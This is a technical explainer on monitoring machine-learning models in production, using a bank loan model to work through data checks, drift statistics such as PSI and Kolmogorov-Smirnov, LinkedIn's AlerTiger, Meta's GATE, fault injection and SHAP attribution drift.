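Software cannot test whether "incomes look normal" until someone defines "normal". For *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked on safety-critical machine learning, mostly for cars and telecommunications. Five struggled to define suitable measures for monitoring a running model. One knew that the model's confidence was important but asked, "what can actually go wrong here?" Another was required to collect data in varying weather but did not know what that meant in practice.

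Most checks on a model like the bank's belong to one of six types.

| Type of check | Example at the bank | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Four columns arrive with the agreed names, all numeric | Yearly salaries in the column for monthly income |
| Missing values | At most 1% of incomes are blank | Zeros in place of real incomes |
| Range | Age is between 18 and 100 | A job that writes 18 for every unknown age |
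| Conditional | An applicant with an employer has an income above zero | An income that is wrong but positive |
| Monotonicity | Raising the income never raises the predicted probability of default | Wrong data entering a sound model |
| Output rate | The bank approves 55–65% of applications | Wrong approvals that offset wrong refusals |

Schema, missing-value, range and conditional feature checks need only the data, but a monotonicity check requires running the model again. To test the rule that a higher income should not raise the predicted probability of default, an engineer can copy 1,000 recent applications, raise each income by 10%, score the copies and count how many predictions went up. Even if none did, the rule could fail for other applicants or for larger changes. Building the constraint into the model during training gives the stronger guarantee that P12 described.

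Conditional rules seem to be the hardest kind of expert knowledge to put into software. Two of the seven focus groups wanted to write rules for how the model should behave in particular scenarios, but they still had to work out how to collect this knowledge and which rules were worth having.

### Libraries for checking data

An engineer could write all six types as ordinary code. Libraries save work by calculating the statistics, storing the rules and reporting what failed.

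TensorFlow Data Validation compares summary statistics of new data with a schema, a file that describes what each column should contain. According to TensorFlow, the library can find problems such as missing features, values out of range and wrong data types. Developers then look at the discrepancies and either fix the data or, if the change is natural, update the schema (TensorFlow, 2018). For instance, a new loan product might add a legitimate new value to a column. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* reported that hundreds of product teams at Google used the system on several petabytes of data a day. This is good evidence that the system can handle a lot of data, but it doesn't show how many faults the system finds.

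Deequ, an open-source library from Amazon, lets engineers write what its creators call unit tests for data. In ordinary programming, a unit test is a short program that checks whether a piece of code gives the right result. As Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, explain, the system translates the rules into queries that compute totals and counts on Apache Spark, software for processing large tables on many computers. The cap on zero incomes needs only two counts:

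count(income = 0) / count(all applications) ≤ 0.04

Deequ can also compare a new measurement with earlier ones. Its creators' slides for the 2019 Berlin Buzzwords technology conference include a check that the size of a table is within three standard deviations of earlier sizes. This check would not detect the problem in the zero-income week, because the bank still receives 10,000 applications. Great Expectations, another open-source library, works similarly and calls each rule an "expectation".

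The bank could use any of these libraries to write a rule that catches the false zeros. But it could just as easily write one that only requires incomes to be present, numeric and not negative, and every false zero would pass.

### Checks on what the model puts out

Data checks work less well for images, video and sound, where no column has a sensible minimum or maximum. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) proposes checking a model's outputs together with its inputs. It defines a model assertion as any function that takes these inputs and outputs and returns a number for how serious a suspected error is, or zero if it finds none.

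For a self-driving car, one such function counts the vehicles detected by a laser scanner but not by the camera. If the count is above zero, at least one of the two detection models is wrong, but the count doesn't identify which one.

Another assertion came from medical experts. A model that classified heart recordings sometimes switched rapidly between a normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. European cardiology guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation, so Kang and colleagues wrote a rule that fires if the model changes its classification and changes it back within 30 seconds. A similar rule at the bank could flag anyone who applies twice in a week with the same details and gets two different scores.

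The team tested six assertions on television news, traffic video, driving data and heart recordings. None took more than 60 lines of code, including shared helper functions. For each assertion, they checked 50 randomly chosen flagged cases by hand and found that the model had made a mistake in 88 to 100% of them, depending on the assertion.

These are impressive results for such short programs, but they show only how often an alarm was justified. Kang and colleagues did not measure what share of all errors the assertions caught, and a rule that fires only on absurd cases could be right every time and still miss nearly all errors. The sample of 50 cases is also small. Even if all 50 alarms were correct, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 94%. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, and the news recordings came from segments already known to be problematic.

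The assertions did find errors that teams would miss with the common method of checking the predictions the model is least certain about. In the traffic video, they caught wrong detections with higher confidence than about 94% of all detections. The zero-income fault could cause the same problem at the bank, because a model given an income of zero may be very sure that the applicant will default.

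### Rules from experts and rules from past data

Writing rules by hand for thousands of features takes a lot of work, so some libraries suggest rules. The paper *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* describes tools that profile a large dataset, propose constraints based on the profile and set thresholds from past measurements.

A person should review the suggestions before using them. Velotio, a software company, tried Deequ on a table of films and television programmes. It found a suggested list of permitted title types sensible but warned users not to accept Deequ's proposals blindly. It recommends a setting that derives the rules from 90% of the data and tests them on the other 10%. This removes rules that fit only a few odd rows, but not rules that reflect a fault in the whole table, because both parts contain the fault.

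Suppose the bank's oldest applicant last year was 84. A tool might propose 84 as the maximum age, and the first 85-year-old would then set off an alert. If the income job had already been writing false zeros for months, the tool would treat 12% zeros as normal and raise no alert. An analyst would make neither mistake, since she knows that people live past 84 and that fewer than 12% of applicants have no income.

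But she will only write rules for problems she can imagine. She might never think to check that employment length is in years, though a tool would detect the change immediately if an upstream team switched to months. Her rules can also become outdated. If the bank starts lending to students, the share of zero incomes may rise to 6% for a good reason, and someone has to raise the cap or set a separate one for students.

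The two approaches work best in sequence. Software can first propose rules for every column, and the analyst can then spend an hour deleting the silly ones, correcting limits and adding rules that the software could not infer from the data. Rejected rules are worth keeping on file with her reasons, or the tool may propose them again the next time it profiles the data.

### Five checks for the loan model

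The bank could start with these five checks. The last column shows what each would do in the week of false zeros.

| Check | Limit | Result in the faulty week |
|---|---|---|
| All four features arrive as numbers, with few blanks | At most 1% blank in any column | Passes |
| Share of applicants with an income of zero | At most 4% | Fails, at about 12% |
| Share of employed applicants with an income of zero | At most 0.5% | Fails, at about 10% |
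| Applications whose predicted probability of default rises when income rises by 10% | None in a sample of 1,000 | Passes |
| Share of applications approved | 55–65% | Fails, at 54% |

The cap on zero incomes catches the fault easily, but a rise in unemployment could also push the share above 4%. The check on employed applicants, which uses employment length to identify who has a job, helps to distinguish the two causes. In a recession, more people without a job might apply, but hardly anyone with a job would earn nothing. If both checks fail, an engineer should therefore suspect a data fault before a change in the economy.

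The approval check fails by one percentage point and would have passed if the fault had affected 8% of applicants instead of 10%. It also gives about five false alarms a year, so people would probably not stop lending because of this check alone. It is still useful because it is the only one of the five checks that covers the decision rule, and it might be the only one to fail if someone mistyped the cut-off.

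The three checks on the features can run before the model scores anyone, so the bank can hold suspicious applications for a person to review. They also don't need a full week of data. On a working day with 2,000 applications, the bank would normally see about 40 zero incomes. The 4% cap allows 80, and the fault produces about 240, so a daily check would catch it on the first day with almost no risk of a false alarm. An hourly check on 200 applications would raise too many false alarms, because chance alone would push the share of zero incomes above 4% about once in every 50 runs.

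The monotonicity check passes because the model itself is sound, so the analyst could study it for days without finding anything wrong.

A slightly different fault would get past all five checks. If the job wrote last month's average income instead of zero for 10% of applicants, every value would be present, positive and believable, and approvals might hardly change. The only trace would be a spike at that average in the distribution of incomes. A statistical test for drift might find the spike even though no analyst had written a rule for it.

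## Detecting unusual behaviour automatically

The bank's five checks miss faults that nobody thought of, such as real incomes being replaced by averages. Software can look for these without a specific rule by comparing new data with older data and raising an alert when they differ more than usual. Engineers call this drift detection when they compare two distributions, and anomaly detection when they follow one measurement, such as average income, from day to day. But data also change for harmless reasons, and engineers can't tell the cause of a change from its size.

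### Setting up a detector

An engineer who sets up drift detection at the bank has four choices to make:

1. A reference period, which defines what is normal. If the engineer uses the training data, the alert will keep firing after any lasting change, such as the launch of student loans. If the engineer uses last month's data, the detector adapts, but a fault that lasts a month becomes part of what is normal.
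2. A window of new data. One day's 2,000 applications reveal a fault sooner than a week's 10,000, but they vary more by chance. Applicants on a Friday may also differ from those on a Monday, so the window and the reference should cover the same days of the week.
3. A statistic, which is a single number for how much the two sets of data differ.
4. A threshold, above which the software sends an alert.

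### Three common statistics

The usual choice in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). The engineer divides income into bands and calculates the share of applicants in each one. If qⱼ is the share in band j during the reference period and Pⱼ is the share now, then

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the customary reading. A PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one.

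The PSI is very sensitive to bands that used to be almost empty. If a band held 0.1% of applicants in the reference period and holds 3% now, it adds 0.10 to the PSI by itself. If the band was completely empty before, the PSI becomes infinite. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* (Haas and Sibbald) offers a closely related measure that avoids such numerical problems.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic needs no bands. For every income x, it compares the share of applicants who earn x or less in the two periods, and takes the largest gap:

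D = max |F_now(x) − F_ref(x)|

D increases a lot when many people move past the same point, but only a little when the change is at the extremes. Even if the richest 1% of applicants all doubled their income, D could not exceed 0.01. It also requires values that have an order. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of how a customer applied (at a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call), which has no meaningful order.

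A third option is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, Mⱼ = (Pⱼ + qⱼ) / 2:

JS = ½ Σ Pⱼ ln(Pⱼ / Mⱼ) + ½ Σ qⱼ ln(qⱼ / Mⱼ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so a nearly empty band cannot make it grow without limit. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends it for this stability, in contrast to the population stability index (PSI), where one band can dominate the result and cause a false alarm.

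### Two changes at the bank

Suppose the bank's four income bands normally hold 20, 30, 30 and 20% of applicants. In the zero-income week, a tenth of the applicants in each band drop into the lowest one. In another week, an advertising campaign brings in more high-income applicants, for whom the model works just as well.

| Income band | Reference | False zeros | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 28% | 20% |
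| Second | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Third | 30% | 27% | 25% |
| Highest | 20% | 18% | 25% |

The next table adds the chi-square test, a standard test of whether two sets of shares differ by more than chance would explain. Its statistic is n × Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ)² / qⱼ, where n is the number of applicants, here 10,000. The thresholds for the chi-square and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests are set so that each test raises a false alert in 1% of weeks when nothing has changed.

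| Statistic | False zeros | Campaign | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.1 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.08 | 0.05 | about 0.016 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0044 | 0.0025 | no customary value |
| Chi-square | 400 | 208 | 11.3 |

The bank gets no alert in either week with the customary PSI threshold and an alert in both weeks with either of the two tests, so neither approach distinguishes the fault from the harmless change.

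A PSI threshold of 0.03 would separate these two weeks, but it would also flag a campaign twice as effective. That campaign, giving shares of 20, 30, 20 and 30%, would produce a PSI of 0.081, more than double the value for the false zeros. The PSI measures how far the distribution has moved, and a successful campaign can easily move it further than a damaging fault.

The choice of bands matters more than the choice among these formulas. If the engineer puts applicants with an income of zero in their own band, that band's share rises from 2% to 11.8% in the faulty week, and the PSI rises from 0.035 to 0.18. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic also works better on the original incomes than on the bands. It is 0.098, and the largest gap is at an income of exactly zero, a useful clue for the engineer.

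Detecting the fault that writes average incomes requires a different measurement. If the average lies in the third band, the PSI is only 0.022, almost the same as for the campaign. The share of applicants with the most common income is a much clearer sign of the fault, since it would rise from about 2% to 10%.

### Thresholds and sample size

The usual PSI thresholds don't depend on sample size. Yurdakul (2018) points out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that banks use them without regard to how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

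An engineer can calculate a better threshold using a simulation that du Pisanie and colleagues describe. The computer draws 10,000 imaginary applicants from the reference shares, calculates their PSI and repeats this many times. The threshold is the value that only 1% of the simulated results exceed. For the bank's four bands it is about 0.0011, so the customary 0.1 is nearly 90 times higher than it needs to be to allow for chance variation.

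The usual threshold is too low for small groups. If the bank calculates the PSI for a group of 100 applicants using ten bands, it will exceed 0.1 by chance about a third of the time. Results close to a threshold are also unstable. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), one feature had an average PSI of 0.256 over 1,000 simulated datasets, but its PSI was below 0.25 in 27.5% of them.

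In large datasets, a threshold based on chance creates the opposite problem, making the detector respond to changes too small to matter. du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a lender whose 100,000 customers go from 50% men to 50.5%. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test flags the change, although few analysts would care about it. Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, found the same problem in real data from a US cancer registry. Chi-square tests flagged most of their comparisons between years, but a measure of the size of the differences never rose above 0.09, and anything up to 0.2 counts as small.

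One answer is to test whether a change is large enough to matter to the bank. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a measure that compares the largest relative change in any band with a limit. The largest change is 40% for the false zeros and 25% for the campaign. This avoids alerts about trivial changes, but the user has to choose the limit, and a large harmless change will still exceed it.

### How many alerts are false

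Suppose a larger lender tests 200 features every day at the 1% level. Even when nothing has changed, it gets 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alerts a day on average, or about 730 a year. If the tests are independent, at least one alert fires on 87% of days. Staff who have to investigate every alert will soon stop reading them.

The lender can make each test stricter by dividing the 1% level by 200, so that a false alert occurs on only about one day in 100. For the bank's income bands, this would raise the chi-square threshold from about 11 to about 23. The campaign's statistic of 208 would still be far above the threshold, so it would still trigger an alert.

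A more promising approach is to react only when a feature and the predictions shift together, as one team told Leest and colleagues it did. At the bank, this rule would ignore changes in features that hardly affect the score. It would still react to the campaign, though, because higher incomes also lower the predicted risk of default.

The pattern across slices can help distinguish these cases. One participant in the same study described a shift in predictions that affected every subgroup, though in different ways. The team took this as an early sign of an internal fault, and the cause turned out to be an outage in a system that supplied its data. The false zeros at the bank would affect all regions and age groups, while a campaign aimed at young professionals would mostly change one group. The pattern is only a clue, because a fault in one region's software would also affect just one slice.

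### AlerTiger at LinkedIn

Teams can also use software that learns what is normal for each measurement. *AlerTiger* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that LinkedIn had used on most of its live models for over a year.

Every day, AlerTiger summarises each feature by numbers such as its mean and its coverage, which is the share of values that are neither missing nor a default such as zero. It then treats each number as a time series:

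1. A neural network predicts today's value from the previous 14 or 28 days and the day of the week. It also predicts a range that should contain the value 95% of the time. It ignores the three most recent days so that a new fault does not immediately count as normal.
2. The system widens the range for measurements that have been erratic from week to week, since these would otherwise cause a flood of alerts.
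3. A second network, trained on examples that engineers had labelled, estimates the probability that today's value is an anomaly. The system flags the value only if it is outside the range and this probability is at least 20%.
4. Filters remove anomalies that last less than two days, are small compared with the expected range, or affect a model that handles less than 3% of the traffic.
5. The owners of the model receive one email that covers all the affected features, with charts and the importance of each feature.

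On the Monday of the zero-income week, the bank's income coverage would fall from 98% to about 88%. A system like this would probably flag the drop that day and send the email after the second day. It wouldn't need a rule about zeros, because somebody at LinkedIn had decided to measure coverage for every feature.

Xu and colleagues tested AlerTiger on more than 1,000 models. They counted an incident as real if the model's owners had found the behaviour concerning or had worked on finding or fixing the cause, and only 18 incidents qualified. Without the filters, AlerTiger found all 18, and 47% of its alerts were real. ARIMA, a much older forecasting method, found 94% of the incidents, and 45% of its alerts were real.

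AlerTiger and ARIMA each raised about 38 alerts, of which 18 were real for AlerTiger and 17 for ARIMA. AlerTiger's accuracy advantage was therefore only one incident, although it ran in less than half the time. Turning on all the filters removed about three false alerts but lost one real incident.

Detecting all 18 incidents is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 85%, and the count leaves out incidents that nobody at LinkedIn noticed. The share of alerts that are real is more informative for a team considering a similar system. It means engineers would investigate about one false alert for every real one, which is much better than two false alerts a day from a single model.

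At LinkedIn, for example, the system detected a shift in nine features after a change to the user interface altered the format of the tracking data. The team retrained the model on the new format, and Xu and colleagues describe the resulting improvement in a business measure as significant but give no figure. The system also detected that several important features had the same value for every member while the company was introducing a new model. The live system had been filling in default values, and the team stopped the rollout until it had fixed the problem.

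### Grouped alerts at Meta

One faulty job can damage hundreds of features at once, and a separate alert for each would overwhelm engineers. In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) studied models with tens of thousands of features, many of them nearly identical. For instance, separate features might record whether a user watched a video for one, two or five seconds. The models were at Meta, according to the earlier version of the paper, *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023). Engineers there had abandoned a previous tool because they had to tune its alert thresholds by hand.

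The new method, called GATE, decides each day whether the latest data are too damaged to retrain a model on. It works in four steps:

1. It summarises every feature by six numbers: the share of values present, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of different values, the share of the most common value, and the distance between today's distribution and yesterday's.
2. It converts each number into a z-score, which is its distance from the average of the past seven days, measured in standard deviations.
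3. It groups features whose summaries tend to move together and averages the z-scores within each group, so that 100 related features count as one.
4. It compares the day's results with those of the most similar earlier days, leaving out days already known to be bad. If even these are very different, it raises an alert.

The last step can account for weekly patterns by comparing a Saturday with earlier Saturdays. The share of the most common value would also reveal the bank's average-income fault.

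Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two datasets, each covering about a month. They counted a day as bad if a problem followed in the live system, which could be higher model error, badly calibrated predictions or fewer clicks. They then adjusted each method to catch 90% of the bad days and measured what share of its alerts were correct. GATE's share was on average 2.9 times that of an earlier method on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second.

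The second dataset was unusual because 44 to 59% of its days were bad, depending on how strict the definition was. With so many bad days, even random alerts would often be right. The first dataset was more typical, but it had only about five bad days under the strictest definition, so one more or one fewer could change the result a lot. The researchers also set the alert thresholds knowing which days had been bad. An engineer who sets a threshold in advance would probably do worse.

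GATE also helped engineers diagnose a drop in one model's performance after they had searched for the cause for several days. The model had more than 10,000 features, and most looked abnormal in at least one respect. The most abnormal group consisted largely of audio features, which pointed the engineers to a fault with sound.

### Developments since 2023

*Auto-Validate by-History* (2023), from Microsoft, automatically generates checks for data pipelines that run on a schedule, such as daily or hourly. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* derives the uncertainty of the PSI, so that a bank can use it as a proper statistical test. This makes false alarms from chance easier to control, but does not help distinguish a fault from a campaign.

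Published tests in live systems remain rare, so AlerTiger and GATE are still unusually well documented despite their small samples.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

In a conference talk, Weichbrodt (2023) distinguished measurements that evaluate a model from measurements that detect a problem. Teams often have to rely on the second kind because labels arrive late or not at all. But they can estimate accuracy without waiting for labels if the model's probabilities are reliable.

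A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, about 5% of the loans it gives a 5% probability of default should default. If a calibrated model makes three predictions with 95, 80 and 65% confidence, its expected accuracy on them is the average, 80%. Similarly, if the bank approves 6,000 loans with an average predicted default probability of 4%, it can estimate a year before the labels arrive that 240 of them will default.

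The estimate can stay accurate when the mix of applicants changes. If more young people apply and the model's probabilities are right for young people, the average will change as it should. But this requires the model to be calibrated within each group. A model that is too optimistic about young applicants and too pessimistic about old ones may be calibrated overall this year, then become too optimistic overall when more young people apply.

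The method fails when the relation between features and outcomes changes. Suppose a recession makes every borrower 50% more likely to default. The 6,000 loans will produce about 360 defaults, but the estimate will still be 240 because the applications look the same as before. The bank can't use this estimate to check whether the model is out of date, because the estimate assumes that the relation the model learned still holds.

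The false zeros also distort the bank's forecast of total defaults. Suppose the bank normally expects 8% of its 10,000 applicants, or 800 people, to default, and the model raises its prediction for the 1,000 affected applicants from 8% to 20%. The expected number of defaults rises to 920, although the applicants are no riskier than before. The bank might conclude that the economy was getting worse and tighten its lending.

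A confidence-based estimate is therefore useful when the mix of applicants changes, but misleading for two other kinds of change. Predictions in live systems may also be badly calibrated, which was one of the three problems that engineers at Meta wanted GATE to warn them about. The bank can check last year's estimates when the labels arrive, but by then the model may have been wrong for a year.

### Holding back some cases

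The bank could find out more reliably what its model gets wrong by approving a few of the applicants the model would reject, as some lenders already do. If the model rejects 4,000 people a week and the bank approves a random 2% of them, it makes 80 extra loans a week, or 4,160 a year. If 20% of these borrowers default and each default costs €5,000, the bank loses €80,000 a week from defaults, before counting any interest from those who repay.

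In return, the bank learns how often refused applicants would have defaulted. Once a year's loans have ended, it would know this rate to within about 1.2 percentage points and could tell whether the model had been too strict.

This method is too slow and covers too few people to catch a fault that lasts a week. Of the 600 people wrongly refused in the zero-income week, only about 12 would get a loan through the random 2%, and the bank would have to wait a year to see that they repaid unusually well. If the fault lasted a year unnoticed, there would be about 624 such borrowers, and the pattern would be easy to see.

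Where random decisions would be illegal or too expensive, a team can ask the people affected. One group told Leest and colleagues that it collected structured feedback from customers on whether an intervention had been appropriate. An applicant refused by a bank is unlikely to be neutral, but could tell the bank that it had the wrong income on file.

### Does drift predict a loss of accuracy?

Drift detection is useful only if changes in the inputs tend to come before mistakes in the outputs. In a recession, accuracy may fall while the features look the same. Inputs can also change with little effect on the outputs. In one of the simulated populations that du Pisanie and colleagues studied, two features changed in ways that cancelled out, so the overall predicted risk stayed nearly the same. They also describe a credit model in which more than two recent credit enquiries indicate high risk.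 If a new lender enters the market and looks up everyone's record, each person gains an enquiry and appears riskier, although nothing about them has changed.

The tests at Meta and LinkedIn give the most direct evidence on real systems. At Meta, unusual inputs helped predict bad days, especially after GATE had grouped related features, but the definition of a bad day included a fall in clicks, which can happen without any fault in the model. At LinkedIn, about half of the alerts flagged something the owners considered a problem. Both companies have far more data than most lenders, and Meta learns within hours or days whether a user clicked. Neither result shows that drift in loan applications predicts defaults a year later.

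Naveed and colleagues list validating such substitute measures as one of their six proposals for future work. A bank could do some of this itself by calculating the drift for each month of the past five years and, once the labels for each month are complete, checking whether the model did worse in the months with more drift. This gives only 60 data points, and they cover only approved borrowers, but a bank that finds no relation at all should be wary of retraining its model every time the PSI rises.

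### Testing a monitor with planted faults

Real faults are too rare to test a monitor on, as LinkedIn's 18 incidents show. An engineer can create more by deliberately damaging a copy of stored data from normal weeks. With this method, called fault injection, the engineer knows exactly when each fault starts and which records it affects.

To test the false zeros, the engineer could set the income of 2, 5, 10 and 20% of applicants to zero in turn and check how each monitor responds. The usual PSI threshold is 0.1, and the credit analyst's written rule allows at most 4% of incomes to be zero.

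| Applicants given a false zero | PSI with four bands | PSI with a band for zero | Share of zero incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.002 | 0.014 | 4.0% |
| 5% | 0.009 | 0.063 | 6.9% |
| 10% | 0.035 | 0.184 | 11.8% |
| 20% | 0.130 | 0.510 | 21.6% |

The PSI with four bands catches only the largest of these faults, because it reaches 0.1 only when about 17% of applicants have a false zero. With a separate band for zero, it also catches the 10% fault. The written rule catches the 5% fault as well, and the 2% fault is borderline. A simple rule is clearly better for foreseen faults, so the engineer should also plant faults that no rule covers, such as incomes replaced by the average or employment length recorded in months.

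Some of the test weeks should contain harmless changes, or a monitor that flags every change will get a perfect score. The 2022 simulation technique can help by generating populations with a chosen amount of change. Xu and colleagues also used artificial data to test AlerTiger, planting one anomaly in each of 863 time series. All the methods they compared did worse as the data became noisier and better as the anomalies became larger. The test was fairly easy because the anomalies were short spikes and lasting shifts, the same two patterns that engineers had labelled for the training data.

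The important results of testing a monitor are the share of faults it detects, the share of its alerts that are correct, and the delay before it raises an alert. Suppose an engineer takes 100 days of stored data and adds faults to 20 of them. If the monitor raises an alert on 16 of those 20 days and on 8 of the other 80, it has detected 80% of the faults, and 67% of its alerts (16 of 24) are correct.

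The second figure will not hold in live use, where faults are much rarer. If one day in 100 is faulty, the same monitor will raise about 0.8 real alerts and 9.9 false ones over those 100 days, so only about 7% of its alerts will be real. The engineer should therefore report how often the monitor fires on normal days, here 10%, and work out the share of real alerts from the number of faults the bank expects.

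The false zeros at the bank cause about 120 wrong refusals every working day. A check at the end of each day would catch the problem after about 120 such refusals, a filter that waits for a second bad day after about 240, and a weekly report after about 600. The two-day filter may still be the better choice if it reduces false alerts enough that staff read the real one.

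## Monitoring which inputs drive the predictions

An alert about a rise in predicted defaults doesn't show which feature caused the rise. At the bank, an engineer can check the four features one by one. In a model with 2,000 features, many will change each week, and most of those changes will hardly affect the predictions. An attribution measures how much one feature contributed to a prediction. A team that tracks attributions over time can see which features are moving the predictions and check those first.

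### What a SHAP value measures

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is one of the most popular attribution methods. It uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. For a model, the members are the features, and the amount to divide is the difference between one applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

Suppose a smaller loan model has only two features, debt and income. Each is either high or low, a quarter of applicants fall into each combination, and the model predicts these probabilities of default:

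| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 2% | 4% |
| High debt | 6% | 20% |

The average is 8%. An applicant with high debt and a low income gets 20%, which leaves 12 percentage points to divide between the two features. The calculation reveals the features one at a time:

1. If debt comes first, the average prediction for people with high debt is 13%, so debt adds 5 points. Revealing the low income then raises the prediction from 13% to 20%, so income adds 7.
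2. If income comes first, the average for people with a low income is 12%, so income adds 4 points. Revealing the debt then adds 8.
3. The SHAP value is the average over both orders, which is 6.5 points for debt and 5.5 for income.

The order matters because high debt and a low income together are worse than the sum of their separate effects. Averaging over all orders avoids favouring whichever feature comes first. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, write the general rule as

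φᵢ = (1 / M!) × Σ [f(P ∪ {i}) − f(P)]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum runs over all M! orders in which a computer can reveal them. P is the set of features that come before feature i in a given order, and f(P) is the average prediction for people who share the applicant's values for those features. The bank's four features have 24 possible orders.

SHAP values have three useful properties. They add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, as 6.5 and 5.5 add up to 12. If a model changes so that a feature contributes more regardless of the other inputs, that feature's SHAP value can't fall. If adding a feature never changes f, its SHAP value is zero. Lundberg and colleagues cite a proof that no other method of dividing up f has all three properties.

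LIME, another popular method, fits a simple linear model that approximates the original model for cases similar to one applicant's. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

### Choosing a baseline

Every SHAP value depends on a baseline, the group of people whose average prediction is the starting point. In the example, the baseline was all applicants. If the bank instead compares the same person only with applicants who have high debt, the starting point is 13%, debt contributes nothing and income contributes the remaining 7 points. Both explanations are correct, but the first explains why this person seems riskier than the average applicant, and the second explains why she seems riskier than other people with high debt.

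When a team compares attributions over time, it has to keep the baseline fixed. A linear model shows why. For such a model with independent features, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, give the SHAP value of feature i as

φᵢ = aᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where aᵢ is the feature's coefficient, xᵢ the applicant's value and μᵢ the baseline average. Suppose the bank's model lowers the predicted probability of default by 4 points for each extra €1,000 of monthly income, and the average income is €3,000. (A real model would have to level off at high incomes, since a probability can't be negative.) An applicant with a false zero then gets −4 × (0 − 3) = +12 points from income.

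In the zero-income week, a tenth of applicants have a false zero, so income's average contribution rises from 0 to 1.2 points. The other three features stay near zero. An engineer who sees the average prediction rise from 8% to 9.2% can therefore tell that the whole rise comes from income. But if the bank recalculated μᵢ from each week's applicants, the average contribution would be zero every week, including the faulty one.

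### From single predictions to a trend

Each SHAP value applies to one prediction, so a team has to summarise thousands of them before it can follow a trend. The signed average, used above, shows whether a feature is pushing predictions up or down compared with the baseline. The average absolute value shows how much the model relies on the feature and is the usual way to rank features by importance.

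Either average can hide what happened to individuals. A rise of 1.2 points could mean 1.2 points for everyone or 12 points for one applicant in ten, and only the second suggests that a job has damaged some of the records. Lundberg and colleagues found the same problem in a model of death risk. Blood protein had little importance on average but a very large effect on the predictions for a few people. They recommend plotting one dot per person for each feature, so that rare but large effects are visible.

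### Amazon's ranking score

SageMaker Clarify, a tool from the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), reduces the comparison to a single number. It ranks the features by importance in the training data and again in the live data, then measures how well the rankings agree. The measure is the normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which comes from the evaluation of search engines. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the formula:

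NDCG = DCG / iDCG

DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

iDCG = Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

In these formulas, f′ᵢ is the feature in place i of the live ranking, fᵢ is the feature in place i of the training ranking, and a is a feature's attribution in the training data. Identical rankings give a score of 1, and the software raises an alert when the score is below 0.90.

Suppose the training attributions at the bank are 0.40 for debt, 0.30 for income, 0.20 for employment length and 0.10 for age. The ideal sum is

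0.40/1 + 0.30/1.585 + 0.20/2 + 0.10/2.322 = 0.732

If income falls to last place in the live data, the sum becomes

0.40/1 + 0.20/1.585 + 0.10/2 + 0.30/2.322 = 0.705

The score is 0.705 / 0.732, or about 0.96. Other rankings give these results:

| Live ranking, most important first | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, income, employment, age | 1.00 | No |
| Debt, employment, age, income | 0.96 | No |
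| Income, debt, employment, age | 0.95 | No |
| Employment, debt, income, age | 0.88 | Yes |
| Age, employment, income, debt | 0.75 | Yes |

If a faulty job wrote the average income for every applicant, income could fall to last place. The model would then have no real information about anyone's income, but the bank would get no alert. As long as debt stays in first place, no reordering of the other three features can bring the score below about 0.95.

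The false zeros would be even harder to detect. If the average size of income's contribution is normally 4.8 points, it rises to 0.9 × 4.8 + 0.1 × 12 = 5.5 points in the faulty week, an increase of about 15%. That takes income from 0.30 to about 0.35 on the scale above, still behind debt. The ranking doesn't change, so the score is a perfect 1, because the formula uses the live attributions only to put the features in order.

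When an alert fires, its entry gives the overall score but has no field for the feature that moved, according to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*. An engineer has to open the full analysis to find it. The bank would do better with a separate limit for each feature's average contribution, such as an alert if any of them moves by more than half a point.

Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe the service that runs these comparisons on a schedule. They argue that a change in attributions can be a sign of falling accuracy before any labels arrive. Their experiments cover when to retrain a model, how much computing power data collection uses, and how to detect changes in bias, but not whether the ranking score finds faults.

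The bank could no longer sign up for either product, because AWS closed both to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using them. AWS's *Clarify availability change* advises customers to run the open-source SHAP library themselves and treat attribution drift as another measurement in their own monitoring. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* states that the replacement supports attribution drift, but none of the seven ready-made solutions it lists mentions monitoring it, so a new customer would probably have to write that part.

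### Attributing the model's error

Lundberg and colleagues also used SHAP values to explain a model's error, by replacing the prediction in the formula with the squared difference between the prediction and the true outcome. A feature's value is then negative if using the feature reduced the error and positive if using it increased the error.

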